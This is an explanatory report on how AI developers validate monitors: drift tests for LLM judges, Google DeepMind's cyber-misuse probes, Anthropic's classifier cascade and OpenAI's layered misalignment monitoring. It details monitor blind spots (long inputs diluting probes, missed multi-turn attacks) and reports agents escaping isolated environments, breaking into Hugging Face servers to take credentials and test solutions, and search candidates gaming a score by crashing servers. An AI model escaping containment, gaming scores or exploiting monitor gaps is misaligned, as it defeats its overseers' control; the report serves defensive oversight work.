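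An account that starts at 1 and takes only fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it got there more often, a gambler who stopped at 20 would come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This is called Ville's inequality. Because the limit covers the account's whole history, the developer can check the account after every answer and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm. Li runs two accounts for each quality that the judge scores, one betting on leniency and one on strictness. Five qualities make ten accounts, and each must reach 100 before it raises an alarm, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

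Small changes in the judge take a long time to detect. At the stake above, the account would typically need about 540 re-scored anchors to reach 20. If the judge re-scores one anchor for every five live answers, that takes 2,700 live answers. Steady re-scoring is meant for unannounced updates, since after an announced one a developer can find out much sooner whether the judge changed by re-scoring the whole anchor set at once.

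The guarantee also requires an exact baseline. Li's experiments replayed saved scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge may score the same answer differently on different calls, so the baseline is an estimate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how estimating the baseline affects false alarms in a similar betting test on classifier scores. At most 0.8% of simulated streams set off a false alarm when the baseline was known, compared with 1.0% to 4.5%, depending on the classifier, when it was estimated from 500 scores.

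### Deciding which one changed

The anchor test runs alongside a main monitor that checks live traffic for falling quality. In Li's set-up, a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every answer, and a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores about 30% of them to correct the cheap judge's scores. Because the strong judge's scores are the reference, the main monitor can raise a false alarm about the system if that judge becomes stricter.

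If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "system". If the anchor test raises one first, or within a set number of answers after the main alarm (the guard window), the verdict is "judge". The guard window is needed because a stricter judge lowers the live and anchor scores together, and the main monitor may reach its threshold first. The verdict is also "judge" when both the system and the judge have changed, since the main alarm relied on the changed judge.

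Li tested the method on human-rated items from two public datasets: 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting after item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five items.

| What changed | Verdict counted | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "judge" (a false alarm) | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
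| System got worse | "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| A more lenient model replaced the judge | "judge" | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge received a stricter prompt | "judge" | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, and system got worse | "judge" | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The experiment produced the more lenient judge by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model, though Li describes the change as a silent version update. The swap raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. The rule never gave the verdict "system" in these runs, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge mostly raises them. Detection was slow, typically coming about 500 items after the swap. With 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 items, the test detected the swap in only 4 of 60 runs on either dataset. A classical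 change detector with a carefully tuned threshold did no better on HelpSteer2 even with the full anchor set, detecting the swap in 8% of runs.

The stricter prompt is the harder test. It told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the main monitor. The table shows results with a guard window of 300 items, where 10 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs with this prompt ended in the verdict "system". With a window of 50 items, 29 did. Seven of the ten came from runs in which the system really had got worse too, so the verdict was half right. On TL;DR, all 120 runs ended in "judge". (Li's abstract gives 240 out of 240, but the results table covers 120 runs.)

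Having too few anchors can make the verdict wrong as well as late. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used the smaller anchor budget with a 50-item window, the rule attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the judge had changed, because the main monitor crossed its threshold long before the anchor test could. Using the strong judge on more live answers makes this worse, because the changed scores reach the main monitor faster. A developer who improves the main monitor this way therefore has to re-score anchors more often too.

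The full arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and re-scoring anchors accounts for 20 of those percentage points. It performed worst on ordinary declines in quality, missing 17 entirely in 60 HelpSteer2 runs.

### Changes that an average can hide

The anchor test tracks average scores, but an update can also change which answers a judge prefers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of 300 proposals. Using it in place of version 3.1 changed 59% of the selections for the top 30%. Its average score also moved, but correcting for that can't separate proposals that now receive the same score.

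Zhang and Yang therefore propose an audit of about 200 anchor scores that checks for three problems in order. If the scores have bunched together, the developer should not use the new judge. If the ranking has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same judge, the developer should re-score the old items with the new judge. Recalibrating the scores is enough only if nothing but their general level has changed. Li's model swap shows why the ranking needs its own check. The average verbosity score rose by just 0.07, but the two judges' verbosity scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.46.

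### What fixed anchors miss

Anchors come from past data, so they can't show how the judge handles new kinds of input. In the earlier example, the judge favours length and the system starts writing longer answers. The live score rises while the anchor scores stay the same, and the developer concludes that quality has improved, though the anchors have only ruled out a change in the judge. Checking whether the judge is still accurate requires human labels for current answers, which random review of live traffic can provide.

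Without labels, a developer can look for unfamiliar input by testing whether the distribution of a monitor's scores has changed, but harmless variety also sets off such tests. Leong set an alarm threshold for a safety classifier on fairly uniform traffic, then added harmless creative writing, code and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

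Even on familiar inputs, the mix of anchors affects the result. One update that Zhang and Yang tested, from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, made the judge stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on their anchors but by only 0.11 on a broader pool of proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. Anchors can also understate a change. If an update lowers scores by 0.25 on coding questions alone, and these make up a tenth of the anchors, the average anchor score falls by only 0.025.

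Anchors also lose their value if they leak into the judge's training data. The judge could then reproduce the human labels on the anchors without having become any more accurate on other answers. The test might still raise an alarm, because the gap has changed, but error rates re-estimated from those anchors would be too favourable. This is a particular risk for public datasets, and Nvidia released HelpSteer2 specifically for training reward models. (A leak into the evaluated system's training data does no harm to the anchor test, since the anchor answers are already written.)

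There is little evidence on how often judges have seen their test items. Sunkavalli gave judges the first 150 words of public essays and checked whether they could continue the text from memory. None of the 22 cases examined showed signs of memorization. A judge that can't continue an essay from memory could still have learned which essays got high marks, so private anchors are safer.

Finally, human standards can change while the labels stay the same. Suppose the developer decides that medical answers must now mention when to see a doctor. A judge updated to follow the new rule will disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted, while one that ignores the rule will look stable. Li recommends having people re-label the anchors from time to time. Because the answers are the same, any systematic difference between the old and new labels comes from the raters or their instructions.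 The developer then has to compute a new baseline.

### Comparing two monitors on live traffic

A canary classifier is a second monitor that scores the same live traffic as the first. A large disagreement between their scores triggers an alarm. The method needs no human labels and works on new inputs as soon as they arrive, so it is an appealing addition to fixed anchors.

Leong tried it on 200 queries, with GPT-4o mini as the main monitor and GPT-4.1 as the canary. The main monitor cost $0.017 per 1,000 queries and the canary $0.223, so adding the canary made monitoring about 14 times as expensive. Running the two in sequence raised the median delay from 0.7 to 1.8 seconds, though Leong estimates that running them at the same time would bring it to 1.2 seconds. None of the 150 harmless queries set off an alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.5%.

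The canary method flagged one of the 50 harmful queries. The two models agreed on the rest because both had mostly recognised them as harmful, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78. Twenty of the queries carried strings of text designed to fool a different classifier, but these had little effect on either model. The 2% detection rate shows how little a canary adds when the main monitor is working, but it doesn't show how well this pair would do if the main monitor failed. In a separate test, disagreement between the classifier DeBERTa and Meta's Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 inputs that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe after an attack.

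Two monitors can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and their scores look the same in either case. Suppose the main monitor and the canary each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful outputs. If their errors are unrelated, the canary catches about 90 of the main monitor's 100 misses. If they share 80 of their misses, perhaps because their developers used similar training data, it catches only 20. Repeated samples from one judge can also share errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that panels made up of such samples add little when the errors are correlated.

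Trends in disagreement are hard to interpret for the same reason. A rise could come from a change in either monitor or in the traffic, and without labels the developer can't tell which. A fall doesn't necessarily mean that the monitors have become more accurate. In the example, they disagree on 18% of the harmful outputs when their errors are unrelated and on 4% when they share most of their misses, although each monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

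## Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini

A second monitor takes less compute in a cascade than as a canary that scores everything. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a cascade on requests to Gemini, Google's family of language models. An activation probe screens every request for signs that the user wants help with a cyberattack, and a language model judges the requests for which the probe's score is inconclusive. The findings informed the probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini.

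Cyber misuse is difficult to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A student may ask how a famous breach happened, and a programmer may ask how to find weaknesses in code before someone else does. Requests also vary enormously in length. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several code repositories, and a harmful request may take up only a few dozen of those tokens.

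### From token activations to one score

The probe reads each token's activations from a single layer, halfway through the model. A linear probe scores each token separately, using a weighted sum of its activations. The developer needs one score for the whole request, and the simplest way to get it is to average the token scores.

Averaging token scores works well enough on short requests. Suppose harmful tokens score +4, all others score −1, and the monitor flags any average above 0. A 100-token request with 50 harmful tokens averages +1.5, so the monitor flags it. If the same request also includes 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average drops to about −0.9997 and the monitor misses it.

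An attention probe uses a weighted average instead. A small neural network first reduces each token's activations to 100 numbers. From these the probe calculates a relevance, s, and a value, v, and the score is

score = sum of (exp(s) × v) / sum of exp(s)

with both sums taken over all the tokens. The probe does this with ten different sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the results. Training gives high relevance to the tokens that best distinguish attacks from other requests. But each token's influence is still a share of a total that grows with the input. If 20 harmful tokens each weigh 1,000 times as much as an ordinary token, they make up 99.6% of the weight in a 100-token request and about 2% of it among 900,000 tokens.

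Taking the maximum avoids this, because harmless tokens can't pull a maximum down. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 100-token request would set off the monitor 0.01% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token request would do so 59% of the time.

The probe that Google DeepMind selected for most of its tests calculates the attention-weighted average of every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so text outside the highest-scoring run can't dilute it. With equal weights, one stray token at +4 among nine at −1 gives an average of −0.5, which is below the threshold, while ten harmful tokens in a row at +4 each give an average of +4.

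### Testing on data unlike the training data

The training set was small and almost entirely short. It held 1,928 attack requests, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 conversations that develop into attacks over several turns. The researchers kept separate data for testing, and a third collection for choosing thresholds and picking the best of several trained probes. (Machine-learning researchers call this third collection a validation set, but "tuning set" is clearer in a discussion of validating monitors.)

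These collections differ on purpose. The ordinary training requests came from one Google product, and the ordinary tuning and test requests from another. The ordinary short requests in the tuning set were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. A threshold chosen on the tuning set was therefore tested on a kind of traffic that the tuning set did not include.

Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attacks and a set of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The researchers made long inputs by embedding short requests in code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Of the 2,147 long attacks, the researchers excluded 1,711 containing a request that also appeared in the short training data, because a probe could have done well on these by recognising the request. This left 436.

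### Weighting the errors

The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on the tuning sets:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses on a set of attacks. Google DeepMind gave harmless security questions the lowest weight because it considers occasional false alarms on them acceptable.

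The weights apply to rates, so the relative weight of one missed attack and one false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, ordinary requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, and under the ten-to-one weighting a missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, it counts about 10,000 times as much. A developer who copied these weights for another service could be making a very different trade-off without realising it.

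Google DeepMind ranked its probes with a measure that first gave misses a weight of 1. The selected probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary short requests but missed 16.7% of short attacks and 10.0% of long ones. These miss rates looked too high to the researchers, so they raised the weight to 5. With that weight, the selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones, and false alarms on ordinary short requests rose to 0.7%. The researchers published both sets of results. The change seems sensible, but it means that they had seen results before settling on the measure.

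### What the probes missed

The table gives error rates on four of the nine test sets. The weighted error in the last column also covers other kinds of requests, such as multi-turn conversations.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary requests | False alarms, long ordinary requests | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
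| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe (highest ten-token average) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The averaged linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. It hardly flagged any long inputs, so it raised few false alarms on them. A developer who watched only the false-alarm rate in use would therefore not notice the failure. The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones, even though its training data contained no long inputs. An attention probe switched to a maximum caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long ordinary requests.

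Without long inputs in the tests, a developer would have preferred the ordinary attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks. When the weights are applied only to short ordinary requests and short attacks, that probe's weighted error is about 1.2%, compared with 1.4% for the selected probe.

Training on long inputs also solves the problem, but it was 22 times as expensive as training on short ones, partly because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well after training on short requests, though its tuning set included long ones. So a probe trained on short requests can work on long ones, provided the developer has long examples for choosing its design and threshold.

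The researchers also tested shifts other than length. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfold over several turns, about twice the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively cheap language model prompted to act as a judge. This is not very surprising, since the training set had only 41 such conversations. No probe or language model did best on every test set.

The linear probe may also have been a weaker baseline than necessary. On a group of public datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a typical AUC of 0.81, while an earlier study's linear classifier reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Better settings might well have reduced the 13.69%, but averaging would still have diluted a short passage in a million tokens.

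### How certain the ranking is

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the tuning set. The error bars for probes show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100. They are wide, and they leave out the chance variation from having a limited number of test requests. The error bars for the language models measure only that variation, so the two kinds are hard to compare.

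The miss rates on long attacks correspond to 229 misses out of 231 for the averaged linear probe and seven out of 231 for the selected one. In a sample of this size, seven misses are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. The selected probe is clearly better than the linear probe, but its lead over Flash on long attacks, seven misses against 14, could be due to chance. The differences between the three best new probe designs were not statistically significant.

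In the researchers' results table, a variant of the selected probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) and better only than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.71%). This contradicts their statement that the variant outperforms all the language models. Whether probes beat language models in this study depends on how heavily misses count. Under the earlier weighting, the selected probe had a lower error (0.88%) than every language model, including Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%), although the variant was very slightly behind Pro.

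The comparison may slightly favour the probes, because their thresholds were tuned to the weighted error, while the language models only gave a verdict. The researchers tried nine prompts for the language models. None improved on the original prompt for both misses and false alarms, because each reduced one but increased the other.

Google DeepMind also automated part of the search for better probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. The system tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the ordinary attention probe and perfect performance on test data. But the gains on the test set were smaller than the tuning scores suggested. The researchers think a large early gain came partly from lucky training runs, much as a judge picking the best of many replies tends to overrate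 the winner. They reduced this effect by training each candidate several times.

In early runs of another AlphaEvolve search, which looked for difficult test prompts, some candidates scored well by crashing the server. The scoring rule counted a missing reply as a success, so the researchers changed the rule to count it as a failure.

### Deferring uncertain cases to a language model

The selected probe is too inaccurate to block users on its own. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, its error rates on short requests imply that about 12% of the requests it flags would be attacks. Running Flash on every request would reduce false alarms, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much as running the probe.

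The cascade uses two thresholds. The probe classifies a request as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Flash classifies the rest. To find good thresholds, the researchers sorted the requests by probe score and started by deferring all of them to Flash. They then gave requests back to the probe, either from the bottom of the list as harmless or from the top as attacks, each time choosing the end that added less weighted error per Flash call saved. This procedure gives the lowest error available for any given number of Flash calls.

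The best combination deferred about 8% of requests to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. Deferring 8% of requests would cost about one-twelfth as much as using Flash for everything if they were of average length, so the deferred requests were presumably shorter. Nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing which requests to defer, since sending a random 8% to Flash would have reduced the probe's weighted error only from 2.64% to about 2.59%.

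Deferring more requests than this made the results worse. Flash has a lower weighted error overall, but it makes different mistakes from the probe. It wrongly flagged 14% of short, harmless security questions, while the selected probe flagged 7%. If the probe got 5 of its 1,000 most confident verdicts wrong and Flash would get 20 of the same requests wrong, deferring them would add 15 errors, and the developer would pay for 1,000 more calls. For the same reason, a more expensive second monitor isn't always an improvement. Cascades with Flash had lower error than cascades with Pro at every level of spending, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning.

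These results are probably a little optimistic. The researchers plotted the trade-off between cost and error by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the best point partly reflects the particular requests in that set. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting. The error bars for most points on the curves also overlap, so the evidence for deferring some requests is stronger than the evidence for deferring exactly 8%.

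### Anthropic's version

Anthropic built a similar cascade to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that screens all exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange.

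Google DeepMind's probe monitors only requests, while Anthropic's also monitors the reply as the model writes it, because a reply that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. Monitoring the reply as it is written complicates training, since each label applies to a whole exchange but the probe must score every token. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, standard training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening.

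Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving some tokens more influence on training than others. The weight of each token is

weight = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over the exchange

where the score is the probe's output before conversion to a probability, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. A token with a score of 3 has about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop a reply.

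Averaging over 16 tokens, like Google DeepMind's ten-token runs, prevents one odd token from triggering the monitor. Anthropic's probe let through more attacks when the researchers removed either the averaging or the weighting. It also did worse with fewer layers. It normally reads activations from every layer, while Google DeepMind's probe reads them from one.

The two companies also use the second monitor differently. In Google DeepMind's cascade, Flash's verdict replaces the probe's. Anthropic combines the two scores:

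final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This works best if the two monitors make different mistakes, which the canary method also needed. Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, none of whom had contributed to the training data. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on these same exchanges, which inflates every pair's results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

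The latest cut in cost comes from replacing the first stage with a probe. In an earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model that cost a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, that cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. The probe costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cost.

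The table compares four systems. A serious failure is an attack strategy that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious failures found by testers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading whole exchanges | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
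| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify from the design, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the previous generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none, so the difference between the two cascades could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the testers' rewards and replaced half of the eight questions partway through the series, so the four counts don't come from identical tests.

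Anthropic describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but this is relative to the 0.38% of its original classifiers. The two systems immediately before the probe cascade refused less traffic than the cascade does. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores live traffic without affecting replies. This is a good check on distribution shift because it uses real requests, but it can't show how people would change their requests after a refusal.

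Neither company's monitor is fully robust against people who deliberately try to evade it. These systems use the scores to sort traffic, not as rewards for training the monitored model, so the main threats to the original validation are evasion by users and changes to the model. For example, Anthropic's offline tests used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but its production probe reads Sonnet 4.5, so the offline results describe a different probe. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can let harmful requests through even when the classifier is accurate. They recommend testing the complete system and repeating the tests with human attackers, because a developer who relies only on synthetic tests may overfit the monitor to them.

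## OpenAI's layered monitoring and the random review of unflagged activity

OpenAI uses a cascade to watch its own models during training, testing and internal use. It is longer than the cascades that Google DeepMind and Anthropic built to catch people misusing a model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring followed by human response. Many of the monitored models are agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running code and using other software. The monitors look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating a test.

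### What each layer sees

The early layers use little computation, and the later ones use more on cases that need closer study. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI sets to catch as much as possible, accepting extra false alarms. Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the post, this reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted.

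Layer 2 is an agent that investigates what the reviewer flags. It can read the monitored agent's full history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It needs this context because scanning a server, for example, may be required by a cybersecurity test or may be the start of a break-in. OpenAI has security investigators for cases where someone may need to step in, and alignment investigators for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate risk.

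On sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs. A log kept elsewhere will usually show the connections an agent made, even if the agent gives a false account of what it did.

Two kinds of work skip the probes and go straight to layer 1: frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train the most capable models, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes" and doesn't elaborate. Perhaps probes set to catch nearly everything would flag so much of this work that screening it would save little. If the probes flagged 10% of activity, reviewing that plus a random 5% of the rest would mean reviewing 14.5% of all activity at layer 1. If they flagged 80%, layer 1 would review 81%, a small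 saving for the risk of missing something. A training run also keeps changing the model, which can make a probe out of date.

For both kinds of work, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. An agent can do a lot within one turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

### Reviewing what the probes pass

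If nobody examines the activity that the probes pass, the developer can measure the probes' precision (the share of flags that were right) but not their sensitivity (the share of bad items they caught). OpenAI therefore also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to layer 1. According to Diario TI, the company does this because it is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

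Suppose the probes pass 1,000,000 items, the reviewer examines a random 50,000 of them, and 3 turn out to be bad. Each sampled item represents 20, so the probes missed an estimated 60. Chance could easily have made the count 1 or 6 instead of 3, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 12 to about 175. With 12 bad items among the million, the sample would contain 0.6 on average, and three or more only about 2.5% of the time. With 175, it would contain about 9 on average, and three or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

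If the probes also correctly flagged 540 bad items, their estimated sensitivity is 540 out of 600, or 90%, with a range of about 76% to 98%. Without the sample, the developer would know only about the 540 bad items the probes caught.

Even if the review found nothing, the probes could have missed some bad items. If 60 of the million items were bad, a 5% sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

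The estimate also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad item it reads. If it recognises only 60% of them, 3 found means about 5 in the sample, and the number missed by the probes is about 100 rather than 60. In general,

estimated misses = bad items found / (share sampled × reviewer's sensitivity)

The interval also has to be divided by the reviewer's sensitivity, which makes it about 21 to 292. The relevant sensitivity is for items the probes missed, which may well be lower than the reviewer's overall figure because some bad behaviour is hard for both the probes and the reviewer to recognise. If it were 30%, the estimate would be 200.

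Measuring that sensitivity directly takes a lot of work. If the reviewer missed 2 bad items among the 50,000, people would have to read about 15,000 of those it passed to have a 50% chance of finding at least one. A developer can also plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many the reviewer catches, but this measures sensitivity only to the kinds of misbehaviour the developer thought to include.

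The reviewer's false alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable item in 10,000, it would add 5 false cases to the 3 real ones, so the investigators have to confirm each case before anyone multiplies the count by 20. The interval also treats the items as independent, so if all 3 real cases came from one agent's run, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

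More observation narrows the range. If four periods like this one produced 12 bad items, the estimate would still be 60 missed per million, but with a range of about 31 to 105. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. Pooling the periods only makes sense if the model and the work it does stay much the same, and OpenAI changes both often. Still, the sample always comes from current activity, so it can reveal a decline in the probes' performance that a test before deployment could not.

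A random sample is a poor way to catch a single serious event. At a 5% sampling rate, one dangerous item that the probes don't flag has a 95% chance of going unread. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviewed some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and its cybersecurity evaluation incidents occurred in that traffic. At that rate, if 60 of a million items were bad, the sample would have only an 11% chance of including any of them.

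### What an alert sets in motion

The security investigator decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes if paging (automatic calls to the staff on duty) is switched on. Responders examine the evidence and affected systems and try to contain the incident. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically while the investigation continues.

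OpenAI limits paging because there are too many false alarms. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts about most other work wait until office hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. Axelsson described the same problem in intrusion detectors, where false alarms limit what people can do with the true ones. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

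OpenAI also tracks misalignment flags across training steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run, according to *How we measure alignment*. But it doesn't lower the reward for flagged samples or remove them from training, because a penalty might teach the model to hide misbehaviour in its written reasoning rather than stop misbehaving.

This keeps the monitor out of the reward, but some pressure on the score remains. If OpenAI repeatedly modified runs until flags became rare, it would be selecting for models that the monitors don't flag, and some of those might misbehave in ways the monitors miss. A few decisions about whole runs exert far less pressure than a reward applied to every sample, and the random reviews and investigations give OpenAI some chance of noticing such misbehavior.

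OpenAI also monitors some outside customers' use of its most capable models, but its response to flagged cases is weaker. Flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's staff. Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and ask the user to review what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

### How well the monitors work

As early evidence, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the monitor for its internal coding agents agreed with what employees had reported. This check is worth making, because a monitor that missed problems people had already noticed would clearly be inadequate. But employees report only what they notice. If agents do 100 bad things and employees report the 20 most obvious, a monitor that catches 19 of those and 30 of the other 80 agrees with 95% of the reports, yet its sensitivity is 49%. Employee reports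 are also a poor reference for training runs, where no user is present to report problems.

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was more serious. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in a store of software packages to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and reached test solutions in its database. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these evaluations, so the incident revealed a gap in coverage but did not show whether the monitors of the time would have recognised the attack.

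OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, which was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop the agents.

The replay is weaker evidence than a fresh test because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had also expanded the system considerably after the incident, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes widening the monitors' coverage during a two-week pause in training. The system would pass the replay whether it had become good at recognising escapes in general or only this one. The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings produce on ordinary work, and nobody outside OpenAI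 has published a check of the result.

The response to an alert might also come too late. The July incident began in an evaluation, and under the paging rules that Diario TI describes, an alert about an evaluation sent at six on a Friday evening might wait until nine on Monday morning. That is 63 hours, about twice the warning time in the replay. An automatic pause would solve this, but only if the alert was a type that triggers one.

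OpenAI could run a fresh test by freezing the monitors, having people who didn't work on them devise new incidents, and publishing how many the monitors caught and how many false alarms they raised on normal activity. The number of incidents also matters, because a system that catches only 5% of incidents would pass a one-incident test 5% of the time. Catching 20 out of 20 would be reasonable evidence that the detection rate is above about 86%, at least for the kinds of incidents tested.

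OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and found that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production. This supports using past incidents to guide development, which is different from using the same incidents to measure the result.

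The September detection is OpenAI's best evidence because it happened live. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an isolated environment through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its containment. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

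The September escape was the same general kind of event as the one in July but took a different route, so the monitors can apparently recognize more than the details of the Hugging Face attack. This is only one success, though, and OpenAI knows about it because the monitors worked. An escape they missed might never be recorded, so OpenAI can't calculate how often the monitors catch escapes from the detected ones alone.

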